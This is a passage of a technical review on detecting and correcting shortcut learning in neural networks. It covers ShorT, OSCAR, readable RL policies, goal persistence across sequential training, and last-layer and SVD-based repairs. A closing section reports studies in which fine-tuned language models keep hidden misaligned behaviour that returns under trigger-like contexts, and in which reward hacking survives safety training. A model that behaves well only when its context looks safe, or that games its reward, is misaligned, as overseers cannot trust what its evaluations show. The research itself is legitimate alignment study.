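Brown and colleagues used multitask learning to detect shortcuts. They varied how strongly a network encoded age and checked whether its errors changed, rather than only testing whether it encoded age.

Age affects the risk of many diseases, so a model that uses it is not always making a mistake. They therefore define a shortcut as an effect of the attribute that makes the model less fair without considerably improving its performance. This is broader than the usual definition, which covers only features unrelated to the task.

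The method, called ShorT, has four steps:

1. Train a network with one head for the diagnosis and another for age, and multiply the age head's gradient by a weight λ before it updates the shared body. A positive λ strengthens the encoding of age, and a negative λ reverses the gradient and weakens it. Repeat this with 25 values of λ and five random seeds, which gives 125 networks.
2. Freeze each network's body and train a new linear layer to predict age. A larger error means that the body encodes age less strongly.
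3. Measure how the network's errors depend on age. Fit one logistic curve to the detection rate among patients with the disease, and another to the false-alarm rate among patients without it. The average size of the two slopes is called the separation, s. A value of 0 means no consistent relationship with age. A value of 0.02 means a difference of about 22% per decade, because e^(0.02 × 10) ≈ 1.22. (Strictly, this is a difference in odds.)
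4. Calculate the rank correlation between encoding and separation across the networks, leaving out those with an AUC below 0.8. If networks that encode age more strongly are consistently less fair, the result indicates a shortcut.

To check the method, the researchers removed some patients from the training data to make two datasets, one with a stronger link between age and fluid around the lungs and one with almost no link. They also applied the method to enlarged hearts in chest X-rays, with race as the attribute, and to acne in a model that diagnoses skin conditions.

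| Task and attribute | Difference in average age | Correlation | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lung fluid and age, original data | 3.1 years | −0.224 | 0.016 |
| Lung fluid and age, biased data | 11.2 years | −0.668 | < 0.001 |
| Lung fluid and age, balanced data | About 0 | 0.116 | 0.22 |
| Enlarged heart and race | Not applicable | 0.469 | < 0.001 |
| Acne and age | 18.6 years | −0.177 | 0.075 |

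The measure of age encoding is an error, so a negative correlation indicates a shortcut. The measure of race encoding is the AUC for predicting race, so a positive correlation indicates one. The method found a strong shortcut where the researchers had created one and none after they had balanced the data. Balancing the data left AUC essentially unchanged, at 0.883 compared with 0.882. On the biased data, reversing the gradient roughly halved the separation.

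The clearest evidence that encoding and reliance differ comes from networks that encoded age about equally well, with errors between 8.5 and 9.5 years. A probe for age would have scored them about the same, but their average separation was 0.0016 (a 1.6% difference per decade of age) when trained on balanced data and 0.0384 (47% per decade) when trained on biased data.

The acne model encoded age strongly and detected acne much less often in older patients, but Brown and colleagues found no shortcut. They suggest other causes for the gap, such as less accurate labels or too few examples of how a condition looks in some groups. However, the correlation of −0.177 is only slightly weaker than the −0.224 that counted as a shortcut in the original X-ray data. With roughly 100 networks, each correlation has a standard error of about 0.1, so the acne result is better described as inconclusive.

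ShorT tests whether a training set-up tends to produce a shortcut, but doesn't measure the shortcut's strength. It requires attribute labels and enough patients in each group to measure fairness reliably. If changing λ hardly changes the encoding, the correlation means little.

Reversing the gradient may also remove disease features that vary with age. Fairness could then change because the network has lost those features, rather than because it has stopped using age. This possibility is hard to rule out because, in the original X-ray data, weaker encoding of age slightly improved fairness but reduced overall performance.

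### Attribution maps and unsuspected shortcuts

Attribution maps can be produced without naming a shortcut in advance, so they might reveal unexpected ones. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They added known artefacts to training images to produce models that verifiably relied on them, then assessed whether explanations would reveal this reliance to someone who did not know about the artefact.

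"Post hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation" tested whether three kinds of explanation can reveal a model's reliance on a spurious artefact in its training data: attribution maps, measures of the model's response to chosen concepts, and rankings of the training examples that influenced an answer. All three were ineffective when the user didn't know which artefact to look for, especially when it was hard to see, such as a slight blur in the background. Attribution maps also sometimes indicated reliance on an artefact that the model did not use.

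*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) concludes more favourably that some explanations may reveal unknown shortcuts. It proposes a way to score different types of explanation on a common scale. Both papers evaluate explanations by comparing models with and without the shortcut, but a developer checking a single model usually has no shortcut-free version to compare it with.

Attribution maps need an accompanying behavioural test, as the CoinRun critic shows. The critic's maps highlighted the end wall at least as much as the coin, which suggested that the wall mattered. Only a comparison of images with and without a coin showed that the coin had no discernible effect.

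### Comparing maps across three models

Achara and colleagues developed OSCAR, a method for cases where people suspect that a network relies on an attribute but can't see how that attribute appears in an image. For example, networks can predict a patient's sex from a brain scan, although doctors generally can't identify the features that reveal it.

OSCAR compares three networks: the one under test, a baseline trained on the same task with balanced data, and one that predicts the attribute. It divides each image into regions and, for each network, ranks them by average attribution. It then takes each region's median rank over all test images to get one ranking per network.

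If the tested network and the attribute predictor use similar regions, their rankings will correlate. But they may do so simply because both resemble the baseline, so OSCAR calculates a partial correlation that removes this common part:

ρ = (r_TA − r_TB·r_AB) / √((1 − r_TB²)(1 − r_AB²))

Here T is the tested network, A is the attribute predictor, B is the baseline, and each r is the correlation between two rankings. Suppose r_TB = 0.9 and r_AB = 0.8. If r_TA is 0.72, the partial correlation is zero, because the baseline fully explains the similarity between T and A. If r_TA is 0.90, the partial correlation is 0.69.

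The researchers tested OSCAR on the hair-colour photographs, the chest X-rays, and brain scans in which sex correlated with Alzheimer's disease. The partial correlations ranged from 0.76 to 0.97 for the heavily biased networks. The results were stable across random seeds and different ways of dividing the images.

They then raised the share of exceptions in the training data from 0.5% to 40% for the photographs and X-rays. The partial correlation fell in both cases, but the probe results for the photographs hardly changed. OSCAR therefore tracked the shortcut better than the probe did.

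In the photographs, the correlation fell below zero. Achara and colleagues think this is because the gender cues were concentrated in particular parts of the face. It may also reflect a weakness of partial correlation. When the tested network closely resembles the baseline, removing the baseline's ranking leaves little behind, and even a tiny remaining difference can produce a large positive or negative value.

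Similar maps don't prove that two networks use the same feature, since one region can contain several features. Achara and colleagues also reduced the influence of the suspected regions inside the trained network and increased that of regions linked to the task. The table shows the effect on worst-group accuracy and includes a control in which they moved the weights to the wrong places.

| Data and network | Unchanged | OSCAR weights | Misplaced weights |
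|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, ResNet50 | 20.8 | 74.8 | 21.1 |
| Photographs, InceptionV3 | 17.2 | 38.0 | 27.1 |
| X-rays, ResNet50 | 25.9 | 30.3 | 21.2 |
| X-rays, InceptionV3 | 34.6 | 33.4 | 26.1 |

The first row is good evidence that OSCAR found regions that affected the network's answers. The X-ray results are much weaker, perhaps because the relevant cues were spread across the image or because lung fluid appears in different places.

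OSCAR needs attribute labels, roughly aligned images and enough balanced data to train the baseline. Anyone with these labels can measure worst-group accuracy directly, so OSCAR mainly adds information about where the shortcut may be.

### Policies that people can read

Designers can instead build a policy whose rules people can inspect. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) did this for Atari games in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*. Their agent receives a list of objects and their properties, such as position and size. Fixed functions then calculate relations between the objects, such as distance and speed. These objects, properties and relations form a concept bottleneck, because the policy can't use anything else in the image. A small neural network learns to choose actions from them, and the researchers then convert the network into a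 decision tree, a series of yes-or-no tests that ends in an action.

In Pong, each player moves a paddle up and down to return a ball. The decision tree showed that the agent based its moves on the vertical distance between its paddle and its opponent's, and largely ignored the ball. The researchers then found that the game's built-in opponent follows the ball with a short delay, and that the vertical positions of the ball and the opponent's paddle had a correlation of 0.996. The ball also flickers, which may make the paddle the more reliable cue.

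The researchers then made the opponent invisible while it continued to play. Scores fell to the level of random play for both the readable agents and ordinary deep networks. Yet the deep networks' attribution maps had highlighted the ball and both paddles, which looked like a sensible basis for playing Pong.

Hiding the opponent also makes the screen unfamiliar, so this test alone could exaggerate the agents' reliance on the opponent. Delfosse and colleagues also used a version in which the opponent stays visible but stops moving after it returns the ball. Its position then no longer tracks the ball's, though both remain on screen. This version is also a better test for a wrong goal, because an agent pursuing one should skilfully line up with the stationary paddle.

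To correct the shortcut, the researchers removed the opponent from the list of objects and retrained the agent. The new agent could play both the ordinary game and the version with the invisible opponent. It scored 17.5 in the ordinary game, compared with 17.2 for the readable agent that could use the opponent's position, so the shortcut had brought no clear benefit.

In another game, *Kangaroo*, inspecting the policy showed that the agent punched monkeys instead of climbing to rescue a baby kangaroo. Punching monkeys earned more reward, so the fault was in the reward and this was not goal misgeneralisation. Readable policy rules can expose unwanted behaviour, but someone still has to check whether the reward encouraged it.

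The method depends on having the right concepts. Delfosse and colleagues obtained nearly perfect object information from the game's memory, which would not be available in most real settings. If a shortcut involved something missing from the list of concepts, the readable agent could not use it but ordinary deep agents still could, so inspecting the readable agent would not reveal that they relied on it.

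### A decision tree that follows the wall

Marton's doctoral thesis, *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026), presents a similar case in DistShift, a small grid world where the agent has to get past lava to reach a goal. In training, the goal was always in the top right corner and the lava never moved. The case first appeared in *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (2024).

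The policy was a decision tree, and each test checked whether a certain object was in a certain square near the agent. The tree showed that the agent had learned to keep an empty space on its left, which made it follow the wall, and to avoid lava. It had not learned to look for the goal. This rule solved the training level, and its average score of 0.939 was close to the 0.951 of an ordinary neural network.

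When Marton moved the goal and the lava, the agent, whose policy was a decision tree, got stuck. Policies that people could not read failed in the same way. After the agent trained on levels with random positions, its tree contained tests for recognising the goal and moving to it, and the agent solved the new levels.

Marton calls this goal misgeneralisation, but an agent that gets stuck may just be unable to handle the new layout. The case is stronger evidence that a readable policy can reveal a shortcut before anyone tests the policy in a new environment. Even so, DistShift was an easy place to look for a shortcut, because its designers built it to test for this kind of failure.

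A decision tree is a trustworthy explanation only if it is the policy that runs. Many methods train a neural network first and then approximate it with a tree, but Marton trained the tree directly. On a pendulum-balancing task, an ordinary network scored −191, the directly trained tree scored −323, and two trees that approximated a network scored −1,251 and −854. Either approximation would have been a poor explanation of the network's behaviour.

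The directly trained trees for the control tasks had about 50 nodes on average, which a person can reasonably inspect. A policy for a more complicated task might need a tree too large to understand.

The methods require different information in advance and fail in different ways:

| Method | What must be known in advance | What a positive result shows | How it can miss a shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
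| Cue swap | The suspected cue and a way to change it alone | The output depends on the cue | Nobody suspects the cue, or the test is too small |
| Simplified environment | Changes that make the task easier | The agent depended on something that changed | The changes leave the shortcut intact |
| Agent-versus-device comparison | The possible goals and their prior probabilities | The behaviour is goal-directed | The proxy goal is not on the list |
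| Probe | Labels for the feature | The model encodes the feature | The probe is too simple to read it |
| Shortcut testing | Attribute labels and a suitable fairness measure | Fairness varies with how strongly the model encodes the attribute | Encoding varies too little, or the groups are too small |
| Attribution map | Nothing to produce it, but often the cue to interpret it | A region may have influenced the answer | The cue is hard to see or overlaps the core feature |
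| OSCAR | Attribute labels and balanced training data | The model ranks regions like an attribute predictor, beyond their shared similarity to the baseline | The maps are inaccurate, or the images are poorly aligned |
| Readable policy | The concepts that the policy may use | The policy's rules use the cue | The cue is not among the concepts, or the policy is too large to read |

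## Do shortcuts survive further training, and how can one tell?

A learned goal or shortcut can survive further training, particularly if following it never gives a worse result during that training. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* provides some of the clearest evidence. It trained agents on one goal, or on two goals in sequence, and then tested what they pursued in new mazes.

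### Agents trained on two goals in sequence

Each training maze was an 8 × 8 grid with walls in random places and one object, such as a red cross. Reaching the object gave a reward of 1 and ended the episode, and every other step gave a reward of −0.1. The objects came in three colours (black, red and blue) and four shapes (cross, diamond, plus and ring). The researchers trained 12 agents, one for each combination. They then made eight copies of each agent and trained each copy on a different red or black object. This produced 96 two-stage agents, or 108 agents including the original 12.

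Each test maze held two objects, some of which had a new colour or one of two new shapes. The 24 possible objects make 276 pairs, and each agent played 100 episodes with each pair. The researchers recorded which object the agent reached first, or whether it reached neither within 200 steps. Training had given the agents no reason to choose consistently between two objects.

To check whether the agents' preferences were coherent, the researchers scored every object for every agent with the Elo system from chess. If one object scores d points more than another, the agent should choose it with probability 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)), which is 76% for a 200-point lead. The preferences were fairly coherent, since scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the agent's more frequent choice in 89.73% of the remaining pairs, leaving out near-ties. This average covers nearly 300 agents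 because it includes 190 others, most of which trained with a second, unrewarded object in the maze.

The researchers measured how much an agent valued a feature by averaging the scores of all objects that had it. An agent trained on blue diamonds and then on red crosses still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds, and it valued crosses as well. The same pattern held across the agents trained in two stages. But their second-stage mazes contained only the new goal, so an agent never lost reward by pursuing an old one. The experiment therefore shows that a goal can persist when further training doesn't penalise it, but doesn't test whether it would persist under a penalty.

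An old goal could also block the learning of a new one. An agent trained on red diamonds and then on red crosses came to value red more, but it valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on red crosses did. It already pursued red objects, so it could reach the new goal without learning much about its shape. Similarly, corrective training may do very little to improve a model's use of the core feature if an old shortcut still works on most of the new examples.

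The order of training mattered when the two goals shared a feature. Agents often valued the cross shape much less if it belonged to the second goal than if it belonged to the first. When the goals had nothing in common, order had no strong effect.

Shape influenced these agents more than colour on average, whereas the earlier maze agent preferred a yellow gem to a red line. But the effect varied widely among individual features, with crosses the strongest and black the weakest, perhaps because the walls were also black. An agent trained on red diamonds preferred red objects to diamonds. The feature an agent favours evidently depends on the particular colours and shapes, so neither result supports a general rule.

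### Predicting preferences from training history

The researchers also developed latent policy gradients, a method that predicts an agent's preferences from the list of goals it trained on. It replaces the agent's 4.8 million parameters with ten numbers, w, and simulates how training changes those numbers.

Let φ be a list of an object's features, with a 1 for each feature it has and a 0 for each it lacks. The object's value to the agent is

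v = φ · Sw

where the matrix S sets how easily each feature gains value. If the maze contains only this object, the predicted probability that the agent reaches it is p = 1/(1 + e^(−v)). Simulated training on a goal increases

J = p + τ·h(p)

where h(p) = −p·log p − (1 − p)·log(1 − p). The function h is the entropy, which is largest when p = 0.5. It stops the simulated agent from becoming perfectly reliable, and τ sets how strongly it does so.

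The gradient of J with respect to w is

(1 − τv)·p(1 − p)·Sᵀφ

This always points along Sᵀφ, in one direction or the other, and reaches zero when v = 1/τ. If training continues until then, the result is

w_new = w + [(1/τ − v) / ‖Sᵀφ‖²]·Sᵀφ

Training adjusts the goal's value to 1/τ and divides the change among the goal's features. If earlier training has already given the goal some value, the change needed is smaller.

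Suppose that all features gain value equally easily, that τ = 1, and that every value starts at zero. The model then predicts these feature values:

| Training | Red | Blue | Cross | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Blue diamond, then red cross | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 0.75 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

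In the third row, training on red diamonds gives red and diamond a value of 0.5 each. A red cross is therefore already worth 0.5 when the second stage begins. That stage adds only the remaining 0.5, split equally between red and cross. The cross shape ends up with a value of 0.25, half of what it has in the first row, as in the blocking experiment. A red diamond is now worth 1.25 and a red cross only 1, so under this model the agent would slightly prefer its old goal to the new one.

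If some features gain value more easily than others, the split is uneven. With a scale of 2 for crosses and 1 for red, an agent trained only on red crosses would value the shape at 0.8 and the colour at 0.2. These shares are the same as in the earlier two-feature classifier, and for the same reason. With the fitted matrix S, training on one feature can also raise or lower the value of another.

The researchers fitted a model with 57 parameters to the choices of all 298 agents and compared it with simpler models. The table gives the average KL divergence between predicted and observed choices, which would be zero if the predictions were perfect.

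| Model | All agents | Fitted to one-stage agents, tested on two-stage agents |
|---|---|---|
| Latent policy gradients | 0.151 | 0.185 |
| Same, but ignoring the order of the goals | 0.153 | 0.202 |
| Same, but using only the last goal | 0.204 | 0.264 |
| Every outcome equally likely | 0.368 | 0.378 |

Predictions based only on the last goal were clearly worse, so an agent's earlier training matters. But ignoring the order of the goals made little difference on the full dataset, so the order effects, though real, explain only a small part of how the agents differed.

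The model did well on two-stage agents even when the researchers had fitted it only to one-stage agents. This is the more useful result because designers would want to predict the effect of a training stage before running it. However, all the agents used the same network design and training algorithm, and the researchers trained only one agent on each sequence. The researchers also knew every feature that could matter, while designers dealing with a real shortcut often don't know which features to list.

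### Where a shortcut is located in a network

If a shortcut were confined to one layer, designers could retrain only that layer. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (Tsoy and Konstantinov, 2025) tested whether shortcuts are confined in this way in four image networks. The study used "clean" training data, in which a spurious cue was unrelated to the label, and "skewed" data, in which the cue nearly always matched the label. The cue was a digit in the corner of a small photograph, the background in the Waterbirds dataset, or gender in a task about hair colour.

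They divided each network into six blocks, the last being the final layer, and trained some blocks on clean data and others on skewed data. The blocks trained at the same time, so each could adapt to its neighbours as in ordinary training. They tested every network on clean data and measured the shortcut's damage as the difference in error between a network trained entirely on skewed data and one trained entirely on clean data.

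The researchers measured each block's contribution to this damage in two ways. A block's contribution to encoding is the damage that disappears if that block trains on clean data while the others train on skewed data. Its contribution to forgetting is the damage that appears if only that block trains on skewed data. On the photographs with digits, no block accounted for more than 76% of the encoding or 10% of the forgetting. The contributions mostly did not add up to 100%, which suggests that the shortcut depends on how the blocks work together.

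The researchers then looked at groups of blocks, starting from the input. The results for ResNet-18 on Waterbirds show the pattern. The two middle figures are calculated from the shares of the damage the paper reports.

| First five blocks | Final layer | Error on clean data |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | Clean | 2.1% |
| Clean | Skewed | About 2.2% |
| Skewed | Clean | About 7.4% |
| Skewed | Skewed | 18.2% |

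A final layer trained on skewed data did almost no harm if the rest of the network had trained on clean data. This supports the earlier X-ray result, in which freezing a network trained on an unbiased task limited the shortcut. The third row is more relevant to repairing a network that already has a shortcut, since it shows that training only the final layer on clean data removed about two thirds of the damage. Across all the networks and datasets, with one optimiser and the stronger skew, this removed between 67% and 88%.

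Tsoy and Konstantinov describe earlier blocks as mainly encoding the spurious feature and later ones as mainly forgetting the core feature. But a newly trained final layer recovers most of the lost accuracy, so the blocks before it must still encode much of the information this requires. "Forgetting" is therefore a slightly misleading word for what happens in the final layer.

The location of the encoding also varied. In the vision transformer, about 80% of it arose in the second and third blocks when the cue was a digit. When the cue was gender, the block just before the final layer contributed about 60% in all four networks. Designers therefore can't rely on freezing or retraining the same layer every time.

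### Retraining only the last layer

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, found that networks often learn a core feature without using it much. They trained a network on a version of Waterbirds in which every bird appeared on the matching background. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on ordinary test pictures but 94% when the birds were on a plain grey background. A network trained only on birds on grey reached 95.5%, so the first network had learned to recognise birds nearly as well.

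The network had also trained on ImageNet beforehand, which may have taught it about birds, so the researchers trained smaller networks from scratch on pictures with two halves. The top half showed an easy-to-recognise 0 or 1, and the bottom half showed a harder image, such as a car or a truck. When both halves always matched the label in training, the network used only the top half, and its worst-group accuracy was 0%.

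The researchers then froze the network and trained a linear classifier to identify the bottom half of each picture from the network's last internal features. This worked well for digits and items of clothing, but less well for cars and trucks. With exceptions in 1% of the training pictures, it worked well for all three kinds of image. An easy shortcut can therefore prevent a network from properly learning a much harder core feature, but a few distinguishing examples seem to help a lot.

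Their method, Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR), uses the same idea to correct a classifier:

1. Train the network in the ordinary way.
2. Discard its last layer and freeze the rest.
3. Train a new last layer on a small dataset in which all the groups are equally common, with a penalty that sets many of the weights to zero.

| Dataset | Worst group, before | Worst group, after | Average, before | Average, after |
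|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9 | 92.9 | 98.1 | 94.2 |
| CelebA | 46.9 | 88.3 | 95.3 | 91.3 |
| MultiNLI | 65.9 | 74.7 | 82.8 | 82.1 |
| CivilComments | 55.6 | 70.1 | 92.1 | 87.2 |

These results are about as good as those of groupDRO, but DFR needs group labels only for the validation data, which it uses both for training and for choosing its settings. Average accuracy falls because the average gives most weight to the groups where the shortcut works.

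This result weakens the case for auxiliary tasks. In these datasets, the networks already encoded the core feature, but the last layer gave too much weight to the spurious one. An auxiliary task that trains the network to encode the core feature would therefore add little. A small amount of balanced data for the main head was enough to produce large gains, because it changed which features the head relied on.

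DFR also shows why a probe can be useless for checking a repair. DFR changes only the last layer, so a probe for the background gets the same input before and after the repair, even though the classifier now relies on the background much less. Information about the background also remains available to later training, so retraining the last layer on biased data would presumably bring the shortcut back.

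Retraining only the last layer isn't always enough to remove a shortcut. On images whose shape and texture matched different classes, a standard ImageNet network chose the class that matched the shape 21.4% of the time. Retraining its last layer on pictures without the usual textures raised this to 34.0%, while training a whole network on those pictures gave 81.4%.

### Removing part of a fine-tuning update

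Another possibility is to leave the layers in place and undo part of what fine-tuning changed. Sun and Troitskii (2026), in *Shortcuts in the Tail*, did this with three language models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. They fine-tuned the models on four classification tasks, including CivilComments and MultiNLI, and compared each weight matrix before and after:

ΔW = W_fine-tuned − W_base

A singular value decomposition writes this update as a sum of components, σ_i·u_i·v_iᵀ. Each component responds to one direction in its input, v_i, and changes the output along another, u_i, with strength σ_i. The researchers kept only the strongest components and added their sum back to the base weights, without further training.

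The paper measures the gap in accuracy between groups where the shortcut works and groups where it fails. Removing 80% to 95% of the components reduced this gap by 23% to 68% across all 12 combinations of model and task, while accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. The largest reduction, 68% on CivilComments, left about a third of the gap. That is roughly a threefold reduction, although the paper's abstract describes it as up to fivefold.

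On CivilComments, keeping the strongest components worked better than keeping random ones, and keeping only the weakest worked worst. Limiting the update to a small number of components during training also left most of the gap. Sun and Troitskii suggest that fine-tuning puts broadly useful patterns into the strongest components and less consistent patterns, including shortcuts, into the weakest.

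Lim and colleagues found in their kernel analysis that shortcuts were among the strongest patterns, which seems to conflict with this result. Both could be right, because the kernel analysis ranks patterns across training examples, while this method ranks directions in a change to the weights.

A simpler explanation is that removing components partly returns the model to its state before it learned the shortcut. One test shows that this can happen. The researchers added a marker to every negative film review and no positive ones. The fine-tuned model learned the marker and scored about 51% on balanced test data. As they removed more of the update, accuracy rose towards the base model's 87% and the gap disappeared. On the other tasks, they could not determine how much of the improvement came from this reversal. They describe their evidence as preliminary.

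The method needs no group labels to change the weights. But the researchers chose how many components to keep by finding the number that reduced the gap most, and measuring the gap requires group labels.

### When later training hides a behaviour

Developers of language models usually try to correct unwanted behaviour by training on examples of good behaviour. The corrected model may then behave well in most contexts but return to its old behaviour in contexts that resemble the original training. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Conditional misalignment*, using models trained to write insecure code. Such training can make a model misbehave much more broadly, for example by giving dangerous medical advice or praising Nazis. This isn't goal misgeneralisation, because the insecure code is itself bad behaviour, but it is a good test of whether later training removes a behaviour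 or only makes it less visible.

The researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless chat. They asked it eight open-ended questions, such as how to make a quick buck, 100 times each. In half the tests, a system prompt told the model to write its answer as a Python string, which resembles the code it had trained on.

After 10,000 chat examples, the model gave almost no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions. With the coding prompt, the rate was 0.41%, about ten times as high, while the original GPT-4o gave none. This effect is small, because 0.41% is about ten answers across three training runs with 800 answers each, and all of them came from two of the eight questions. Later training removed nearly all of the behaviour, even with the coding prompt.

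The effect was much larger when the researchers mixed the insecure code and the chat examples in a single round of training. Even when 90% of the examples were insecure code, GPT-4o's rate of misaligned answers to ordinary questions stayed below 0.4%. With the coding prompt, the rate was 25.0% when 90% of the examples were insecure code and 22.3% when only 20% were. GPT-4.1's corresponding rates were 43.3% and 31.2%.

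The chat examples in these mixtures acted much like an auxiliary task with different inputs. A model could fit both kinds of data by behaving badly when it saw signs of code and well otherwise. Training on chat afterwards left far less of the bad behaviour, but the amounts of data also differed, so the comparison doesn't show that the order of training caused the difference.

In another experiment, the good and bad examples differed only in subject. The researchers trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions. When the researchers changed a question about being bored on a road trip to one about a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned.

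Some triggers are harder to guess. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 on a dataset that included 90 answers matching Hitler's biography, all to questions in a distinctive format. This normally makes the model call itself Hitler in 31% of its answers to questions in that format. They tried to prevent this by adding the system prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" during training, which was meant to give the odd answers an innocent explanation. Seven of the ten models trained this way called themselves Hitler in at most 1% of answers without a system prompt. The average rate was close to 100% with the training prompt, and it was also substantial with the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters".

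These experiments used small fine-tuning datasets and no reinforcement learning. But Dubiński and colleagues cite a similar result from MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), whose models had learned to reward hack during reinforcement learning. In that study, later safety training removed misaligned behaviour in chat but not in agentic tasks, where a model takes actions for a user.

### Testing for a persistent shortcut

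To find out whether further training has removed a shortcut, developers need to run the same test before and after it, both in contexts that the training covered and in contexts that it didn't. Suppose a reward model has learned to prefer long answers. Its developers train it further on chat responses, using pairs in which raters rejected the longer one. They then add useless filler to 1,000 chat answers and 1,000 answers about code, and count how often the score goes up. The invented results are:

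| Reward model | Chat answers | Answers about code |
|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 70% | 72% |
| After training on the corrective pairs | 8% | 65% |
| After as much training on ordinary pairs | 66% | 70% |

The correction worked for chat, but the shortcut persisted almost unchanged for code, which a test on chat alone would have missed. The control in the last row shows that the improvement came from the corrective pairs and not just from more training.

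Choosing which contexts to test is the hardest part. Developers can list the topics, formats, system prompts and tools in the data from which the model learned the shortcut, then add them to the test questions one at a time, as the researchers did with the coding prompt. Developers are unlikely to guess every cue without the original data, so a record of what the model trained on at each stage is useful.

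A test for agents should offer the old goal and the new one together. The maze agent trained on blue diamonds and then on red crosses could do well in any maze that contained only a red cross, but its older preference became visible when the researchers let it choose between the two. High reward in the second stage is also weak evidence that an agent has learned the new goal. Some agents kept scoring well after the goal changed because the new object had a feature they already pursued.

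As with weak shortcuts, a small test can miss rare behaviour. If a model misbehaves in 0.41% of its answers, a test needs about 730 answers to have a 95% chance of including at least one case. Developers should also report results for each context separately, since an average over many ordinary questions can hide a high rate of misbehaviour in one unusual format.

Probes can help show what remains in the model, but developers should fit a new one after each stage of training, for the reason seen in the experiments with reliance penalties. If swapping the cue no longer changes the output but a new probe still finds the feature, the correction has worked in the contexts tested but may not last. Developers would then need to repeat the cue swap after the next round of training, especially if the new data contain the same correlation.
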